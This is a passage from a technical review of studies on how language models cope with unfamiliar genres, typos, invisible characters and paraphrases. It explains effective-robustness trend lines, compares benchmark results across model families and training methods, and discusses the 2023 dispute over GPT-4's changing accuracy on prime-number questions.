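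Both medical studies used GPT-4 and Llama 3 models, so they leave open whether newer ones give steadier advice.

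## Tests on text from other sources and genres

Most dialect and typo tests use rewritten questions, and a poor rewrite can make a good model look weak. Researchers can avoid this by using unaltered text. They choose a task, such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, and test models on passages that people wrote for different purposes, such as encyclopedia articles, newspaper reports, product reviews or forum posts. They call a difference between such collections of existing text a natural distribution shift.

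These tests use authentic text, with whatever slang, mistakes and odd phrasing its writers used, but the items no longer come in matching pairs. A tweet and a product review differ in topic and length as well as style, one may be harder to judge, and their labellers may have followed different rules. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo find and classify names in text. It scored 36.5 out of 100 on Wikipedia sentences, their starting point, and 51.4 on Reuters news, which was supposed to be harder. The Reuters task was probably easier because it has four types of name, while the Wikipedia task has eight.

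### Distance from a trend line

If a new test set is harder, all models should do worse on it, so other models' results show how large a loss to expect. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used this idea to compare image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted each model's accuracy on a standard test set against its accuracy on a newer one. Models trained on the same photographs lay close to a single line, and on one of the new test sets the line accounted for almost all the variation between them.

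Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below that line:

ρ = s − β(a)

Here *a* is base accuracy, *s* is shifted accuracy, and β(*a*) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Researchers usually fit the line on a logit scale. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, the prediction is

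β(a) = expit( w · logit(a) + b ), with logit(a) = ln( a / (1 − a) )

In this formula, accuracies are fractions between 0 and 1, and *a* / (1 − *a*) is the odds of a correct answer. The function expit converts the result back into an accuracy, and *w* and *b* come from a regression across many models. The logit scale magnifies differences near 100 percent, where each further point is harder to gain, and keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent.

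In the first section's example, model A falls from 90 to 80 percent and model B from 96 to 88. If a line fitted to other models has *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.81, the shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by e^−0.81, or about 0.445. A's odds start at 9 to 1 and should fall to about 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A scored 80, so its effective robustness is zero. B's odds start at 24 to 1 and should fall to about 10.7 to 1, or 91.4 percent. B scored 88, so its effective robustness is −3.4 points, although it lost fewer points than A and is still more accurate.

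The result depends on the comparison group. If the other models had followed a flatter line, with *w* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.07, the predictions would be 80.0 for A and 87.8 for B, and both models would be ordinary.

A harder test set or stricter labelling lowers the whole line, so it doesn't lower any particular model's effective robustness. This makes effective robustness more useful than a raw accuracy drop when the two test sets differ in difficulty. But effective robustness still doesn't isolate style, because a model may lie above the line only through knowing more about the new topic.

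Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, at most weakly predicted robustness to natural differences between photographs. If the same is true of text, results on added typos may be of little use for predicting how a model copes with an unfamiliar genre.

### 350 question-answering models

The largest study of this kind on text is probably *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which covers more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. The base test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The 15 other datasets included passages from Reddit, the *New York Times*, Amazon reviews, film plots, school textbooks and medical articles.

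Almost all the models did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Among those fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, models that did better on SQuAD usually did better elsewhere too, by about as much as a single trend line predicted. Architecture made no difference to effective robustness, which is how far a model's score on other datasets exceeds what the line predicts. Size made little difference either, at least among the BERT and GPT-2 models that Awadalla and colleagues compared. Models trained with either of two methods designed to improve robustness fell on the same line.

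Models that had not been fine-tuned on SQuAD were the main exception. Some answered without examples, and others used in-context learning, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples and the model's parameters stay fixed. Both groups lay well above the line. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on increasing numbers of SQuAD examples, from 16 to 1,024, accuracy on SQuAD rose and effective robustness fell. Fine-tuning evidently taught the models things that helped much more on SQuAD than elsewhere.

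The average combines datasets with different results. Performance barely dropped on newly collected Wikipedia passages, which suggests that new questions alone do little harm if the source stays the same. On quiz questions from *Jeopardy!*, most models without fine-tuning lost their advantage, and only the large GPT-J and OPT-175B kept it.

### BOSS and the first tests of ChatGPT

In 2023, researchers began to test the models behind chatbots on natural shifts. Yuan and colleagues assembled BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets for five tasks: judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and answering questions from a passage. Each task has one base dataset and three shifted ones.

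Earlier work had often paired datasets that were too similar. For example, two popular collections of film reviews, IMDb and SST, scored 85 out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Yuan and colleagues therefore took at most one dataset from each source, preferred those that differed most from the base set, and among these chose the ones on which a model trained on the base set did worst. For sentiment, the base set was Amazon reviews, and the chosen sets were tweets, film reviews from SST, and DynaSent, a collection of sentences selected or written to be difficult for models.

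The table gives accuracy in percent. T5-large was fine-tuned on the Amazon reviews, and the others worked from instructions alone.

| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | Tweets | Film reviews | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 33.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 75.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 46.4 | 29.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.9 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 77.1 | 11.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.6 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 12.4 |

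The two OpenAI models lost about a third as much as T5-large. Part of that advantage arises because Yuan and colleagues chose the shifted datasets partly for T5-large's poor results on them. They left out IMDb, where T5-large scored 92.7 percent, higher than on the Amazon reviews. The comparison between the two OpenAI models doesn't have this problem, and there GPT-3.5 Turbo was no more robust than the older text-davinci-003.

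BOSS also shows that a straight line isn't always the right baseline. When Yuan and colleagues varied the size and training of fine-tuned models, base and shifted accuracy rose together in a straight line for sentiment analysis and name recognition. In question answering, shifted accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, it mostly fell before it rose. They suggest that models of middling ability rely on a shortcut, such as counting shared words, which better models learn to ignore. How the tests were built may also contribute. Taori and colleagues found a similar bend on a set of photographs chosen because one particular model had misclassified them, and BOSS includes several datasets that people wrote to defeat existing models. A straight line through such results would make some models look unusually robust or fragile just because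 of where they fall on the curve.

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested the version of ChatGPT available on February 13, 2023. OpenAI's training data reportedly ended in 2021, so they looked for datasets released in 2022. They used 331 product reviews from the online shop Flipkart and 100 medical cases from DDXPlus, in which a model reads a patient's answers to a doctor's questions and chooses among 50 diagnoses. The scores below are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

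| Model | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-L (435 million parameters) | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 60.6 | 20.2 |

ChatGPT came first or tied for first on both datasets, but on the reviews it tied with a far smaller model, and 100 medical cases are too few to separate scores of 20.2 and 19.6. The study also had no matching base test, such as one on older reviews or cases, so one can't calculate how much accuracy any model lost. A low score on DDXPlus may only mean that choosing among 50 diagnoses is hard. Wang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that product reviews and medical questions are common on the internet and that the data may not be OOD. They argue that the data's later date still makes the test useful. That argument weakens with every new model, yet *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness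 of Large Language Models* (2024) reused the two datasets nearly two years later and assumed they were OOD for the models it tested.

A third test from 2023 used InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) is mainly about whether models can learn arbitrary labels from a prompt, such as "foo" for a negative review and "bar" for a positive one. As a side check, it crossed two datasets, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. This is a very mild shift because SST-2's sentences also come from reviews on the Rotten Tomatoes website, so even a perfect result would be little evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar styles.

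### Examples from the wrong topic

Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) looked more closely at what a model learns from examples in its prompt. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, they gave models five labelled texts and asked them to sort further texts into two genres, such as news and reviews. The test texts were all about one topic, such as sport, while the labelled examples were either about that topic or about anything else. Because the test texts stayed the same, their difficulty can't explain a change in accuracy, which avoids one of the main problems with natural shifts.

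The third column of figures shows results when the prompt also told the model to ignore topic and instead use listed features such as tone, formality and purpose. The drop and error ratio compare the first two columns.

| Model | Same topic (%) | Other topics (%) | Other topics, detailed instructions (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
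| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 76.0 | 21.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 11.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 13.6 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o lost twice as many points as GPT-3.5. This is one of the few cases in which a newer model is less robust by every measure, though GPT-4o was still more accurate with either kind of example. A line fitted on the logit scale to the other five models predicts an accuracy of about 80 percent for GPT-4o with examples from other topics, so its effective robustness is about −11 points. This baseline is rough because it rests on only five models, all with lower base accuracy than GPT-4o, but all five lie within 3 points of the line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost slightly less than Claude 3 Sonnet, but each figure is based on 250 test texts,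 and a difference of six texts is too small to be meaningful.

The basic prompt did not identify the classes as genres. A model had to infer this from the examples, and when those covered mixed topics, a rule based on topic could fit them just as well. Some of the loss may therefore come from the ambiguity of the task. This can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o, since telling it to classify by genre raised its accuracy only from 68.8 to 70.0 percent.

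The contrast with BOSS supports the idea that examples matter most when they define the task. For sentiment, Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo examples either from the Amazon reviews or from the dataset it was being tested on. The choice changed its accuracy by less than 2 points on each of the three shifted sets. The model could already judge sentiment without examples, so it had little to learn from them.

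### One author, ten years apart

People also change how they write over time. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, tested whether models can tell when two German texts are by the same person. The texts span 21 years and all come from one fan fiction website, where the same people write stories, reviews and forum posts. Using one website removes the differences between websites that usually complicate comparisons of genres.

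The strongest method tested was a fine-tuned version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Trained and tested on reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.89 out of 1. Training it on stories or forum posts instead lowered its score on reviews by about 0.2. In most settings, training on a mix of genres recovered much of the loss caused by a change of genre.

F1 also fell as the time between two texts grew. For pairs of reviews written less than a year apart, it was 0.90, and for pairs nine to ten years apart it was 0.69. For forum posts it fell less, from 0.76 to 0.68. Kiefer and colleagues applied the same time gap to pairs by different authors, so a model couldn't use the dates as a clue. They found no consistent change after the release of ChatGPT, but they did not know which texts people had written with AI help.

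These losses differ from those on reworded film reviews because here the model uses style as evidence of whether two texts share an author. If someone's writing has changed a great deal in ten years, even a perfect judge might not find enough clues to match their texts. Without human results, one can't tell how much of the drop on pairs written further apart is due to the model's limitations. The study tested only one version of Gemma, so it doesn't show whether newer models cope better.

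### Why the line needs shared training data

Effective robustness works best when all the models were trained on the same data and the base test resembles that data. Suppose one model was trained mostly on product reviews and another mostly on news, and both score 80 percent on tweets. The first scores 92 on reviews and 85 on news, and the second does the reverse. If reviews are the base test, the line predicts a higher score on tweets for the first model, so the second looks more robust. Using news as the base test reverses this ranking, although the tweet scores are the same.

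Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real image models, some trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and others on YFCC, a collection of photographs with captions. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the base test, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust on the same shifted test when YFCC was the base. Each time, the models that had not trained on the base data seemed more robust because their base accuracy was lower, so the line predicted lower accuracy for them on the shifted test.

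Their remedy is to use a base test for each training set. With two base accuracies, *x* and *y*, the line becomes a plane:

β(x, y) = expit( w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b )

In another comparison, ImageNet models averaged 3.9 points above the trend with one base test but only 0.6 points above it with two, so most of their apparent robustness came from the choice of base test.

The same problem affects the main exception in the question-answering study. The models above the line were those that had not trained on SQuAD, so they may be there more because they scored low on SQuAD than because they did unusually well elsewhere. The best of them still matched the best fine-tuned model on the other datasets, but this doesn't show that in-context learning itself makes a model more robust.

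Even when the training data are known, the trend can fail. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data drawn from several sources, where the share of each label varies by source. It measured accuracy on the group of items a model handled worst. Base performance did not reliably predict this worst-group accuracy on the shifted data, although it changed in a regular way with the size of the shift. If a service's users write in many styles, average accuracy could therefore follow the trend even though the model does much worse for one group of users.

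Shi and colleagues' remedy requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't be used with closed models. Even the 81 models that Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned on chosen prompts had earlier been trained on text the researchers didn't control. A line fitted to the accuracies of twenty closed models may fit well, but a new model could lie above it because it handles unfamiliar text better, or because it trained on more text like the shifted test or less text like the base test. Its accuracies on the two tests can't distinguish these explanations.

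## What open-weight models show about the causes of robustness

When a company replaces a closed model, the new version may differ from the old one in size, training text, tuning and surrounding software. Test scores can't show which of these changes made it more or less robust. Developers often release open-weight models in families, with the same design in several sizes or the same model before and after a stage of training. Researchers can then compare models that differ in one factor while much else stays the same. They can also look inside the models to see how an altered word affects the computation.

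Models in the same family are rarely matched exactly. The Llama 3 models in the comparison below, for example, come from three releases. Many of the models are also far smaller than leading closed models, so a cause found in them may matter less in the larger ones.

### Size

*aiXamine* reports that in three model families, its overall trust score rises quickly with size up to about 4 billion parameters, then slowly. The score averages nine areas, including privacy, code security and refusals of harmless requests, so it is only a loose measure of robustness to style. The last column of this table gives the average accuracy on the ten rewritten versions of the film reviews.

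| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overall trust score | Rewritten reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 63.5 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 73.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 74.9 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 | 76.3 | 86.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 61.1 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 65.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 69.4 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 70.5 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 63.9 | 49.2 |
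| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 72.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 74.0 | 88.6 |

The overall score levels off at 4 billion parameters for Qwen3.5 but not for Gemma 3, which gains almost as much from 4 to 12 billion as from 1 to 4 billion. The style scores better fit the claim that gains level off at 4 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 gains 16 points up to that size and only 4 more up to 27 billion, while Gemma 3 gains 10 points up to that size and 3 more beyond it. The Llama models are less regular, with the 3-billion model scoring 7 points higher than the 8-billion one.

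Some of the early gain may have little to do with style. Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.2 percent, about what guessing would give, so either it could hardly judge the reviews or it often failed to give a usable answer.

Among larger models, size helps more with misspellings than with unusual styles. From Qwen3.5 4B to 27B, the error rate falls from 12.5 to 6.8 percent on reviews with typos and stray spaces, but only from 23.3 to 19.8 percent on biblical reviews at p = 0.6. The second rate is 1.9 times the first at 4B and 2.9 times at 27B. Closed models showed much the same pattern across generations, and damaged sentences could explain part of it in both cases.

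### Instruction tuning

A newly trained language model, or base model, mostly continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good replies, a stage called instruction tuning. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested four models before and after this stage, altering the questions in several benchmarks but not the answer options. The table shows accuracy on MMLU with typos in half the words of each question.

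| Model | Version | Original (%) | With typos (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Base | 49.6 | 44.6 | 5.0 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tuned | 56.9 | 52.3 | 4.6 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 7B | Base | 61.8 | 58.3 | 3.4 | 1.09 |
| Gemma 7B | Tuned | 50.2 | 43.6 | 6.6 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 63.4 | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned | 68.0 | 60.9 | 7.1 | 1.22 |
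| Mistral 7B | Base | 59.1 | 52.7 | 6.4 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | Tuned | 59.6 | 53.9 | 5.7 | 1.14 |

The tuned model loses more in two pairs and less in the other two. The pairs split the same way when Kodavali and Singh doubled or removed letters instead. Most of the differences are small, and MMLU scores had average standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1 point across three random seeds for the alterations. Only Gemma 7B shows a large gap, and tuning also lowered its accuracy on the original questions by more than 11 points.

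Kodavali and Singh nevertheless conclude that instruction-tuned models are more robust. Their evidence comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check. They changed the instructions, for example from a ban on commas to a ban on semicolons, and the tuned models did better. But changing an instruction changes which replies are correct, so this isn't a style shift. Tuned models would also be expected to do better on this test because they were trained to follow instructions.

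Their results suggest that training text matters more. Phi-3.5-mini and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same accuracy on the original MMLU questions, but typos lowered Phi's accuracy by 10.6 points and Llama's by 7.1. Kodavali and Singh suspect that Phi's training on synthetic text and filtered web pages exposed it to few typing errors. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and design.

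On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 2B scored 7.4 percent on the original questions and 22.2 percent with typos in a tenth of the words. Kodavali and Singh count this as resilience, but with ten options per question, guessing alone should score about 10 percent. The original run probably failed for a reason unrelated to spelling, such as answers in the wrong format.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a model on the output of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out long reasoning before answering, has been the teacher for several smaller models. According to *aiXamine*, distilling it into Llama 3.1 8B cut the model's score on adversarially altered text from 56.9 to 2.6 and its accuracy on the rewritten film reviews from 79.4 to 10.0 percent. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 7.9 on adversarial text and 30.5 percent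 on the reviews.

The proposed explanation concerns whose text the student learns from. In off-policy distillation, the student only imitates replies written by the teacher. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's reply *y*, training minimises the average of

−log p_student(y | x)

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own replies, and the teacher's probabilities for each next token serve as corrections. Training then minimises the average of

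D_KL( p_teacher(· | x, y) ‖ p_student(· | x, y) ), with *y* written by the student

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Calculating it requires both models to split text into the same tokens. *aiXamine* says that R1 and its students don't, so developers left this stage out. According to the paper, the student then learns to give the teacher's exact wording a probability close to 1 and becomes overconfident. The boundary between its answers becomes so steep that a small change in the input can push it to the wrong side.

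Overconfidence alone can't turn right answers into wrong ones here, because *aiXamine* had each model choose the most probable token every time. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 60 percent and "negative" 40 percent, raising the first to 99 percent doesn't change its answer. The training must also have changed which answer is most probable.

As further evidence, the researchers compared the models' internal states at the end of 50 adversarial prompts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Llama distilled from R1 averaged 0.09 against the original Llama, while a version made with a different distillation method, which the researchers say provides on-policy correction, averaged 0.83. R1 distillation clearly changed the model a great deal, but a model that has learned to start with a long chain of reasoning will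 be in a different state just before it replies, whatever the wording of the prompt. The researchers report no comparison on unaltered reviews, which could have separated the effect of this habit from any effect of the adversarial wording.

The low scores suggest a simpler explanation, that many replies contained no answer the scoring program would accept. A score of 10 percent is far below chance, so a model must either reverse most of its answers or often fail to give a usable one. If half of its usable answers were right, only a fifth of its replies were usable, and if more than half were right, the usable share was even smaller. The models distilled from R1 tend to reason at length, and *aiXamine* normally cut replies off at 2,048 tokens, so some may have ended before the answer.

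Other results in the study fit this explanation. The distilled Llama still scored 60.5 on code security and 89.2 on accepting harmless requests, so it wasn't failing at everything. Distillation from R1 also doesn't always cause a collapse. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that *aiXamine* also lists as distilled from R1 scored 65.6 on adversarial text and 86.4 on the rewritten reviews.

Across all its models, *aiXamine* found a correlation of 0.75 between scores on adversarial text and scores on rewritten reviews. Format failures could also inflate this correlation, because a model that seldom gives a usable answer will score badly on both. Counting the unusable replies and checking accuracy on the original reviews would show how much of the collapse is due to wording.

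### How altered spelling changes what a model receives

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for a model, usually keeps a common word as a single token. If someone misspells the word, the tokenizer may break it into several fragments that rarely appeared in that order in the model's training data.

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by inserting an invisible character after every letter, space and punctuation mark. The method was originally meant to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. The text looks unchanged to a person, but the model receives "the" as six tokens, one for each letter and one for each invisible character. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

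| Model | Original (%) | One inserted (%) | Two inserted (%) | Three inserted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning off | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning on | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning off | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Inserting one character lowers Qwen3 30B's accuracy by 51 points without reasoning and by 38 points with it. But the model also makes fewer errors on the original problems when it reasons, so the insertion multiplies its errors by about 9.6 either way. *Brittlebench* found the same for Claude, with far milder changes.

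Most of the loss comes from the extra characters, and only part from broken words. To measure the effect of broken words alone, Zhuo and colleagues left out the extra characters and gave the models one token per letter. Accuracy fell from 95.6 to 93.0 percent for Qwen3 32B and from 90.9 to 86.4 for the 4-billion-parameter version, but from 85.3 to 58.6 for the 1.7-billion one. Llama 3.1 70B lost 5 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 13. Apart from the smallest models, most could still work with words spelled out letter by letter.

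How a tokenizer groups characters can still matter a great deal. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character, Qwen3 30B scored only 3.2 percent, lower than with two "A"s. The tokenizer had often merged the single "A" with a neighbouring letter, which hid the original letter inside another token. The odd result disappeared when the researchers forced every character into its own token without changing the text.

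How models recover the words is less clear. If they followed a simple rule such as "skip every second character", they would do equally well on short and long texts. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background text in front of the problems. With reasoning off, the longest version hardly affected Qwen3 30B on clean text (93.2 percent accuracy), but it cut accuracy from 43.4 to 5.2 percent when an extra character followed every real one. When the model wrote out a cleaned-up problem, it also produced whole words instead of copying letter by letter. The researchers infer that the model gradually filters out the noise across its layers. They also found attention heads (components that draw information from other tokens) that focused mostly on the real characters, which supports this.

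### Typos and synonyms inside the model

Ordinary typing errors are much milder. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-2 in six ways and recorded the effects on four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. One measure scores how much a model's continuation of a passage changes when the passage is altered, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. For the smallest GPT-2, at an alteration rate of 30 percent, the score was 0.80 with typos, 0.57 with random words and 0.42 with synonyms.

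The rate for typos applies to letters and the rate for synonyms to words, so the two aren't equivalent. If each letter has a 30 percent chance of a typo, about 83 percent of five-letter words will contain at least one; at 5 percent, about 23 percent will. Typos at the 5 percent rate still changed the output more (0.51) than replacing a nominal 30 percent of words with synonyms. This is some evidence that misspelling a word changes GPT-2's output more than replacing it with another real word.

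In GPT-2, typos and random letters also produced the activations least similar to those for the original passage. Chan and colleagues warn that tokenization distorts this comparison. If a typo splits one word into three tokens, every later word moves two places along, and the measure then compares activations for different words. Part of the measured difference therefore comes from this shift in position.

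To find out which components matter, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-2 on altered text, replacing one attention head's output at a time with its output on the original text. Heads that tend to promote copies of earlier words restored the most predictive accuracy. The correlation between this tendency and the recovery was 0.74 with random tokens and 0.60 with shuffled ones. Chan and colleagues don't claim that copying itself causes the recovery. The results also don't cover typos or synonyms, because the method requires both texts to have the same number of tokens.

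GPT-2 is an old and weak model, and a Wikipedia passage has no single correct continuation. The study can show that a change spreads through a model, but a different continuation isn't necessarily worse.

### Training on paraphrases

If models lose accuracy because some wordings are unfamiliar, training them on several wordings of each question might help. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, then fine-tuned three small models on the resulting data. In the new training format, the model restates the question and checks that its answer still holds.

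Choi's consistency score, XParaCon, starts with a model's accuracy on each of the three wordings of a question, measured with the answer options in different orders:

XParaCon = −log₂( average over questions of SD(acc₁, acc₂, acc₃) )

SD is the standard deviation. If a model is right in all eight orders for two wordings and in four of eight for the third, the accuracies are 1, 1 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If every question came out this way, the score would be about 2.1. Each additional point means half as much variation. The last column below converts the scores back into average standard deviations.

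| Model | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Consistency score | Average SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 78.1 → 79.8 | 2.186 → 2.629 | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 73.8 → 68.5 | 1.924 → 2.316 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | General | 69.7 → 73.5 | 2.663 → 2.854 | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 34.4 → 40.5 | 2.728 → 2.617 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | General | 80.2 → 82.1 | 2.848 → 2.920 | 13.9 → 13.2 |
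| Qwen3 4B | Maths | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.489 → 4.856 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Before training, Mistral had a higher consistency score on maths than Llama, although it got only a third of the answers right. After training, Llama became more consistent on maths, but its accuracy fell by 5 points.

The large gain for Llama on general questions is also hard to interpret. Choi kept only questions on which Llama had been inconsistent, meaning that it answered one or two of the three wordings correctly in every order of the options. Almost any change to the model would make its answers to some of those questions consistent. Choi did not use Mistral or Qwen to select the questions, and they gained less than half as much on general questions.

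At test time, the trained models also received a different prompt, which told them to paraphrase the question before answering. Choi doesn't report how the untrained models performed with that prompt, so the benefit of training alone is unknown. The same two models wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the results don't show whether the method would help with typos, dialect or people's own rephrasings.

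### Rewriting the input first

Without further training, a model can also rewrite an unusual question in standard form and then answer that version. Zhuo and colleagues tried this on the arithmetic problems with one invisible character after each letter. With reasoning off, telling Qwen3 30B to remove the meaningless characters before answering raised its accuracy from 43.4 to 66.0 percent. Showing the model one worked example of the clean-up raised its accuracy to 78.8 percent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the example raised accuracy from 10.0 to 50.8 percent.

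Neither model returned to its accuracy on clean text. With three inserted characters, Qwen3 reached only 8.5 percent even with the worked example. The quality of the rewrite also matters. Zhuo and colleagues had Qwen3 30B judge whether its own rewrites had kept the meaning. With the worked example, it judged 12 percent of them faulty. The final answer was right in 40 percent of those cases, compared with 85 percent when it judged the rewrite accurate.

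Lin and colleagues had models translate dialect questions into standard English, which likewise recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Rewriting can also change the meaning in ways that a benchmark score may not reveal. If a patient writes that a pain is "maybe" getting worse, the rewritten version might leave out "maybe". A short program can delete invisible characters without changing the words, but correcting a typo or translating a dialect requires guessing what the writer meant.

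## Deployed services that change under the same name

Two tests of a closed service may reach different systems, even under the same name. If someone tests standard questions in March and dialect versions in June, the effect of an update in between can be mistaken for an effect of dialect. Studies of such updates have mostly used ordinary questions instead of restyled ones, so they show how much a service can change but not whether updates hurt performance more on unusual styles.

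### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these versions as dated snapshots, so the study compares separately named models. But an update could move customers who used only the alias gpt-4 from the March version to the June version without their changing anything.

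The first version of the paper covered four tasks: maths, sensitive questions, programming and visual puzzles. In the maths task, the models had to think step by step and then say whether a number such as 17077 was prime. Across 500 questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. Within days, *Fortune* reported the fall in GPT-4's accuracy in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…* (Confino, 2023).

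Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always gave the same answer would score either 100 percent or zero without doing any arithmetic. When they ran the same models on 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Even GPT-4's long March replies usually listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

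Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that the results for the original 500 primes stayed the same.

| Model | Version | Primes only (%) | Primes and composites (%) | Implied for composites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March | 97.6 | 84.0 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4 | June | 2.4 | 51.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | March | 7.4 | 49.6 | 91.8 |
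| GPT-3.5 | June | 86.8 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

The revision supports much of the objection. GPT-4's drop in accuracy shrank from 95 points to 33, and its June score of 51.1 percent is what a model would get by calling nearly every number composite. However, giving the same answer every time can't explain the March score of 84 percent, so the four versions were not equally bad on this test.

The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. That removes about 95 percent of the composites in their range of 1,000 to 20,000. If Chen and colleagues' composites included even numbers and multiples of five, GPT-4 could have recognised many of them in March without properly testing whether they were prime.

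The revised paper also has a second maths task, in which the answer is a count rather than yes or no. A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1, as with 19, which gives 82, 68, 100 and then 1. The models had to count how many of the numbers they were given were happy. When not asked to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 scored 27.0 percent in March and 32.0 in June. When asked to, it scored 83.6 percent in March but only 35.2 in June, when it usually answered that there was exactly one happy number. On the original prime questions, its average reply shrank from 821 characters to 4. GPT-4 had apparently stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to, and most of its success in March had depended on doing so.

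### Capability and behaviour

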